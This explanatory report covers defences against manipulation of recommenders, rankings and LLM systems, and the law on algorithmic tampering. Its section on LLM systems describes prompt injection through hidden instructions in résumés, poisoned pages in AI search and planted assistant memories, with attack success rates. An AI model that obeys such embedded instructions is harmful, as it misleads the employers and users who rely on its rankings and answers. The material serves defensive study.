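Trimming, which the TRIM defence applied to warfarin doses, leaves out the records that fit the model worst. A gentler method keeps those records but gives them less weight. LoRec, described in the survey of LLM-based recommenders by Wang and colleagues, uses an LLM to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud and gives suspicious users less weight in training. Customers it wrongly flags lose some influence but keep their accounts.

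Other methods limit the effect of unusual ratings without judging users. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) tested one on MovieLens data with fake profiles designed to demote a film. Its predictions for the film shifted much less than those of two standard methods, which did worse as the attack grew.

Adversarial training exposes a model to simulated attacks while it learns. *Band Together* (2026) applies it to recommenders that use product pictures and descriptions. A program makes small changes to the numbers representing a product's picture and text, calculated to put the product in as many users' top lists as possible. The model then trains on the altered versions. The simulated attacker has full access to the model, which makes it stronger than an ordinary seller.

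In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that neither trimming nor adversarial training guarantees protection against a new attack designed to get around it. Their method takes many random samples of users, trains a separate recommender on each, and combines their recommendations by vote. If there are few fake users, many samples will contain none.

Suppose 1,000 recommenders, each trained on its own sample of users, each name one product for a shopper, and the ten products with the most votes make the list. Fake users get into 200 of the samples. A toaster that had 300 votes before the attack keeps at least 100. To push it off the list, the attacker would need ten other products with at least 100 votes each, but only 900 votes are left, so the toaster stays on the list whatever the fake users rated.

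PORE calculates, for each user, the minimum number of recommendations that must survive any attack by a given number of fake users. In the main test with a million film ratings, it drew 100,000 samples of 500 people from 6,040 users. A single fake user would appear in about 8 per cent of these samples. With ten fake users, 58 per cent would contain at least one. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as fake users are added, and can fall to zero when their share is very large, such as 49 per cent. In the largest test, an earlier voting method designed for classifiers guaranteed nothing against even one fake user.

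Voting did little harm to accuracy when there was no attack. With one standard algorithm, it lowered the share of top-ten recommendations that were films the user had rated from 27.0 per cent, for a single recommender, to 26.3 per cent. With another, it raised the share from 32.4 to 36.3 per cent. The main drawback is the extra computing needed to train thousands of models instead of one.

PORE also doesn't protect against promotion. Even if nine of a shopper's ten recommendations are guaranteed to stay, a seller can still get a product into the tenth place. Jia and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

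### Learning a good order with fake users present

When a shop ranks products by clicks, a product wrongly placed at the bottom can stay there, because customers who don't scroll down never click on it. Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, designed two algorithms to withstand the kind of attack that defeated UCB in the earlier example, in which false responses make a good product look unpopular until it falls to the bottom of the list.

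Their first algorithm, FAR, ranks one product above another only when fake users couldn't have caused the difference. It allows for an error on each side of a product's click rate:

margin = ordinary statistical margin + F / views

F is the number of fake users the shop wants to withstand. If F is 100 and two products have had 1,000 views each, fake users could have moved each click rate by up to 10 percentage points. FAR therefore waits to decide which product ranks higher until the rates differ by more than 20 points plus the statistical margins. After 50,000 views each, fake users account for 0.4 points of the required difference. While the order of two products is undecided, FAR puts the product with fewer views first.

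A shop that can't estimate F can use FORC, which runs several copies of the algorithm at once. The first copy handles about half of the customers, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Copies that handle few customers also handle few fake users, so their conclusions come late but are more reliable. FORC passes these conclusions to the busier copies and discards any copy whose conclusions contradict each other. It also gives the less busy copies click data from the busier ones, at a reduced weight.

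Golrezaei and colleagues proved that the number of clicks FAR loses through bad rankings grows as F plus the logarithm of the number of customers. For FORC, the loss grows as F multiplied by that logarithm. They simulated two million customers choosing among ten products, with about 20,000 fake users concentrated near the start. UCB soon settled on an order that favoured the promoted products, while FAR and FORC both eventually found the correct order. FORC lost fewer clicks than FAR, though it wasn't given the number of fake users. UCB did better than either at first, because the cautious algorithms were still learning.

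In *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that reduces the loss caused by this caution. It divides each product's responses into blocks, records whether most responses in each block were clicks, and converts the share of blocks with mostly clicks back into a click rate. A few false responses can change the result for only a few blocks. They prove that fake clicks add to the loss instead of multiplying it, and that without an attack the loss grows no faster than for the best ordinary algorithms. In representative tests with 40,000 customers, the algorithm lost 91.6 per cent less than an earlier robust algorithm.

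The method may work better on sites where people click often than on most shopping sites. If 5 per cent of views end in a click, most views in even a block of three will end in clicks less than 1 per cent of the time. The algorithm might then need very many views to tell two similar kettles apart.

### Protecting systems built on LLMs

An LLM reads the operator's instructions and the document it is assessing as one stream of text, so it can mistake part of the document for an instruction. Operators can mark where the document begins and ends, as ResumeShield does, and developers can train the model to give the system prompt priority. Even with such measures, requests embedded in résumés succeeded up to 6 per cent of the time in Roy and colleagues' tests.

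A defence that fails 6 per cent of the time is much safer against someone with one attempt than against someone with many. If every new wording had an independent 6 per cent chance of working, an attacker who could test 50 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that worked. Job applicants seldom get to experiment, but website owners can edit a page and check the AI's answer as often as they like. In the earlier tests with paraphrased instructions and coordinated fake customers, attackers who adapted also defeated fixed filters and detectors.

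Operators can also limit what the model can do after reading untrusted text. An LLM that screens résumés could fill in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience, and ordinary code could calculate the score from the form. The form would have no field for a hidden command to rank the applicant first, but invented experience would still count towards the score.

False claims are also the main danger in AI search, and some defences counter them by comparing pages. RobustRAG has the LLM read each page separately and then combines the results, so one planted page can't influence how the model reads the others. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), this guarantees accurate responses even against an attacker who knows the defence, provided the number of planted pages stays within a limit. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for a consistent majority among the pages and favours those the search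 engine ranks higher, so the attacker has to defeat the search engine's spam controls as well as the LLM.

Neither method helps when the attacker has written most of the relevant pages, as with the invented hot-dog championship. Both also work only on pages the search has found. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) points out that if the search misses the right page, the LLM gets no sign that anything is missing.

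An assistant could protect its memory by asking the user before saving anything that came from a link or web page, and by showing where each saved preference came from. These steps would have exposed the "Summarize with AI" buttons. People may approve such requests without reading them if they appear too often, so the assistant should ask only about outside text.

### Controls on insiders

Companies can require two people to approve any change to a weight, cut-off, exception list or prompt. The software has to enforce this rule, because people can bypass a required review, as someone did at xAI in May 2025. For example, the live system can refuse any file without valid digital signatures from two authorised people. The signatures also let an auditor check that the version in use is the one the company approved.

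A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide a change afterwards. Each entry gets a short code calculated from the entry and from the previous entry's code:

code = H(entry, previous code)

A hash function gives each log entry a code, and in practice different texts get different codes. Each code also depends on the previous one, so altering an old entry changes its code and every later one. If the company regularly sends the latest code to an outside auditor, it can't rewrite the log without the auditor noticing. The auditor still can't tell from the log whether the reason someone gave for a recorded change was true.

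In a staged release, a company first applies a change to a small random group of users and compares them with everyone else. One per cent of a million users is 10,000 people, enough to detect the one-point shift in the earlier audit example. But the company has to measure something the attack affects. Comparing total watch time would have missed the attack on video creators, which left watch time unchanged.

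These controls would have helped in different cases:

| Case | Most useful control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion's pain alert | Independent clinical approval | The people who approved it worked for companies that stood to profit |
| Grok's prompt, February and May 2025 | Two signatures, enforced by software | Someone changed the prompt without approval |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Staged release | The fault came from a code update and was obvious once live |
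| TikTok staff promoting their own accounts | Second approver and a log | They misused a tool that had legitimate uses |
| Reported boost to Musk's posts | Outside audit with access to the logs | An owner can overrule employees |

Two-person review would not have stopped the pain alert, because staff at both companies knew its purpose. A staged release might have revealed a rise in prescriptions for extended-release opioids, but Purdue was paying for that result. The independent approval that the settlement now requires would have given the decision to someone with nothing to gain from the alert.

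### Giving newcomers a fair chance

Defences that rely on a track record also restrict honest newcomers, because a new customer has no more history than a new fake account. The influence limiter gives new users little weight at first. Yan and Van Roy suggest that a system expecting 10 per cent fake data could make each new user rate at least 21 products before receiving recommendations.

New and obscure products can also suffer. If only four of the 6,040 users in PORE's film test had rated a film, about 71 per cent of the samples would contain none of the four, and the recommenders trained on those samples would have no ratings of the film to learn from. In AI search, a preference for highly ranked pages that agree with each other can exclude a small site with a correct new finding.

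FAR gives new products a better chance by showing the less-viewed of two products first when it has not yet established which should rank higher. The drawbacks are that shoppers see more untested products and a seller might exploit the rule by repeatedly listing the same product as new. A platform could instead reserve a fixed share of views for new products. If 5 per cent of views went to new products with half the usual click rate, total clicks would fall by 2.5 per cent.

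Platforms can also make fake accounts more expensive to create, for example by asking for a payment card. Yan and Van Roy warn that on sites where people don't buy anything, this would intrude on privacy and drive users away. Where customers already pay, a card requirement could reduce the number of fake accounts the platform has to prepare for, so it could give honest newcomers more influence from the start.

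## Legal duties and penalties

The United States, Britain and the European Union have no general law against manipulating an algorithm, but consumer, health-care, computer-crime and platform laws each cover some forms of it.

| Point of tampering | Main rules | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An item's text | Bans on misleading advertising; fraud law for invented qualifications | Sellers, applicants |
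| Users' recorded behaviour | US and UK rules on fake reviews; US rule on fake followers | Businesses that buy or sell them |
| Training data | EU duty to protect high-risk AI from poisoning; computer-crime law | AI vendors; intruders |
| Weights, settings and prompts | EU disclosure duties; deception, kickback and competition law | The system's operator and its paying partners |
| An assistant's memory | General consumer law, largely untested here | Companies that plant the text |

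### Fake reviews and followers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits businesses from buying or selling fake reviews and from paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. It took effect on 21 October 2024. According to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), the rule also bars selling or buying fake followers and views, but a buyer is liable only if it knew or should have known they were fake.

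That ban covers numbers the public uses to judge someone's influence, so it doesn't apply to fake clicks used only by a shop's ranking software. The FTC could still treat those clicks as an unfair or deceptive practice under its general powers.

According to FTC staff guidance, brokers who sell fake reviews are liable, but ordinary consumers are not, even if they accept money for a five-star review. A shop that only hosts other people's reviews has no duty to check them. A business that pays for reviews must look into obvious warning signs, such as reviews that mention the wrong product or appear too soon after purchase. Shoppers and competitors can't sue under the rule.

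Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations of the Consumer Reviews Rule. The maximum was $53,088 per violation when the FTC sent its first warning letters, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. If a court counted each of 200 fake reviews as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $10.6 million.

Actual payments have been much smaller. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the FTC sent ten warning letters in December 2025 and then brought two cases. The first was against TruHeight, which sells supplements marketed as making children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written reviews and that bots ran social media profiles posing as real users. TruHeight and its two principals settled for a $4 million judgment, most of which the FTC will suspend once they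 pay $750,000, because they can't afford the rest.

The second case, filed in May 2026, is closer to search manipulation. The FTC alleges that Premium Home Service created thousands of listings for home-repair companies that didn't exist, filled them with common search terms, and diverted tens of thousands of people to them. It also alleges that the company used fake five-star reviews to dilute real one-star ones. For example, forty fake five-star reviews would raise the average of a listing with ten real one-star reviews from 1 to 4.2.

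The law is less clear for companies that make review-writing tools. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate consumer reviews. DLA Piper (2025) called this step exceptionally rare.

Britain's ban on fake reviews, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, took effect on 6 April 2025 and goes further than the American rule. A website that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025 the authority secured promises from Google and Amazon to act against fake reviews, after investigations under older law.

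### What the EU requires of platforms

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms don't have to publish exact weights, so X could comply without revealing whether it gives a reply a weight of 13.5 or 5. X would have more difficulty showing that it complied if it secretly multiplied the scores of one person's posts while its explanation mentioned only relevance and engagement.

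Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must assess and reduce their systemic risks, including risks to elections and public health. Article 34 requires them to consider deliberate manipulation of the service through fake or automated accounts.

Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to internal data for studying these risks. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The detailed procedure has applied since 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. Access could help researchers answer questions that they can't answer from outputs alone, but the procedure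 is designed for research and may be too slow to catch an edit that lasts a few days.

Fines under the EU's Digital Services Act can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first, fining X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The Commission made no finding in that decision that X had skewed its feed. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, wrongly describes the fine as punishment for failing to tackle disinformation and hate speech. In January 2026 the Commission widened a separate investigation to examine the risks from X's recommender system.

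### Hiring tools and poisoned data

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, vendors must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden instruction in a résumé plausibly belongs in the last category. Vendors face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches.

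The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. On the later timetable, the duties don't apply to hiring tools yet, but a vendor can rely on the delay only if the amendment is in force.

The duty falls on the company that supplies the system, not on the person who attacks it. It doesn't apply to most shopping recommenders, because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk.

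### Operators who skew their own systems

American anti-kickback law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay or accept anything of value for recommending a product that a federal health programme covers. Each violation carries up to ten years in prison. The law applied to Practice Fusion because Purdue had paid for the pain alert. If Practice Fusion had favoured the same drugs without payment, perhaps because its owner held shares in the manufacturer, prosecutors would have needed a different law.

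Under consumer deception law, a company's liability depends on what it tells people about its ranking. In 2020 the loan-comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that it had sold higher positions in rankings it described as objective. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive, only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their choice. The FTC used the same power against Sitejabber, a review platform it accused of inflating its clients' ratings by collecting reviews before customers had received what they bought. EU law bans search results that conceal payments for a higher position.

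Competition law can apply even when nobody has paid for a higher ranking. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own price-comparison service a prominent place in search results while its algorithms demoted rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Such cases can be brought only against dominant companies, and in Google's case the investigation alone took seven years.

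### The French inquiry into X

French prosecutors are treating an operator's changes to its own algorithm as a possible computer crime. On 12 January 2025, they received two complaints alleging that X's algorithm was being used for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, who cited a narrower range of views on X and personal interventions by Elon Musk. The other came from a public-sector cybersecurity director, who reported a major change to the algorithm and a surge of hateful posts (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*).

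In July 2025, after preliminary checks and contributions from researchers, the prosecutors asked the gendarmerie to investigate two suspected offences: organised tampering with a data-processing system and organised fraudulent extraction of data from one. The tampering offence carries up to ten years in prison and a €300,000 fine, according to the Parquet de Paris (2025) in its announcement of a separate inquiry into TikTok.

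X refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm and real-time data, saying it had a legal right to refuse, according to AFP's *Musk's X calls French foreign interference probe 'politically motivated'* (2025). It also said it did not know the specific allegations (Bloomberg Law, *X Says it Will Resist ‘Politically Motivated’ French Probe*, 2025). Officers searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. X called the allegations baseless and denied any wrongdoing. Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, didn't attend voluntary interviews on 20 April.

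On 6 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The Parquet de Paris (2026) asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In France this step requires serious or consistent evidence of involvement, but it isn't a finding of guilt. In late August, Noude reported that Johanna Brousse, who heads the Parquet's cybercrime section, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. That suggests the judges had not yet taken this step.

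The inquiry has also moved away from the feed. Only one of the nine headings in the May 2026 statement concerns tampering with how the system works. Others concern sexual images of children, sexual deepfakes, Holocaust denial by Grok and the handling of personal data. Neither that statement nor the July 2025 one describes a particular change to the ranking, so prosecutors have still not published evidence that X rigged its algorithm.

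Even with proof of a change, the legal theory would be contentious. France created the tampering offence in a 1988 law on computer fraud, and it fits a hacker more naturally than an owner who is entitled to alter the system. According to the TikTok announcement, prosecutors are comparing how the company's algorithm works with how the company presents it to users, which may indicate how they would answer this objection. On that approach, the wrong would be secretly departing from the description, much as in consumer deception law, but with prison as a possible penalty.

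### Proving intent and harm

Many of the heavier penalties require proof of what someone knew or intended, which an edited weight alone doesn't provide. Prosecutors could show the purpose of the pain alert because they had contracts and internal communications. Without such documents, a regulator may have to rely on rules that don't depend on intent, such as the EU's disclosure duties, which generally carry no prison sentence.

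Harm to an individual is harder still to prove. In the earlier example, a program secretly subtracts one point from every applicant in a group, with a cut-off of 70. Of 100,000 applicants, it rejects 98,214, and 489 of those would otherwise have passed. Any one rejected applicant therefore has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a victim, while civil courts usually require proof that harm was more likely than not. Only the employer or its vendor has the scores that would identify the victims.

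Statistical rules can miss the penalty too. US regulators have traditionally treated a pass rate below four-fifths of another group's as a sign of discrimination by race or sex. If the two groups are otherwise identical and the cut-off is 70, the penalty reduces the affected group's pass rate to 79 per cent of the other's, just below the threshold. With a cut-off of 60, the ratio is 86 per cent, above the threshold, even though the penalty removes more people. The four-fifths figure is only a rule of thumb, and a court can consider other evidence.

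### Text hidden for an AI to read

An applicant who invents a degree risks dismissal or a fraud claim, whether the lie is visible or hidden. Hidden text that lists genuine skills, or instructs the software to rank the applicant first, is harder to classify because it contains no false statement to a person. An employer can reject the application or ban hidden text in its terms. Computer-misuse laws mostly target people who enter or impair a system without permission, and the employer invited this applicant to submit a document. A prosecutor could argue that the invitation didn't cover commands to the software, but courts have not settled this, and a criminal charge would seem disproportionate for one line in a résumé.

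A website owner's false health claim is misleading advertising even if it reaches the customer through an AI answer. A hidden instruction that contains no false claim may breach only a search engine's spam policy, and the usual penalty is a lower ranking or removal from the search results. The "Summarize with AI" buttons are easier to challenge because they hide their second purpose from the user, which is a material omission under existing consumer law.

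### Is ranking an editorial choice?

X says the French inquiry threatens free speech, and American law supports part of that objection. In 1974 the US Supreme Court held that Florida couldn't force a newspaper to print replies from politicians it had criticised. A federal court in New York applied similar reasoning to search in 2014, when it dismissed a suit accusing the Chinese search engine Baidu of hiding pro-democracy writing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to order them can be protected expression. A government with the power to decide that a feed was unfairly biased could also use that power to favour its own side.

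The judges in *Moody* left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A formula that maximises predicted clicks expresses less of an opinion than an editor's front page. Treating a ranking as the company's own speech can also make the company responsible for it. Later in 2024, a federal appeals court allowed part of a lawsuit against TikTok over a child's death to proceed for that reason. It held that the law shielding platforms from liability for other people's content didn't cover TikTok's own recommendations.

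The argument that ranking is an editorial choice is strong against a law that dictates the order of posts, but much weaker against one that punishes operators for lying about how they chose that order. A newspaper may favour a candidate, but it may not sell a place on its list of best kettles and call the list independent. The argument has little force in hiring or medicine, where people use scores to decide how to treat applicants or patients, not to address the public. Disclosure duties carry some risk, because officials could demand internal records to punish a platform whose politics they dislike. That is a good reason to have courts or independent regulators supervise access, but it doesn't give operators a right to mislead their users.
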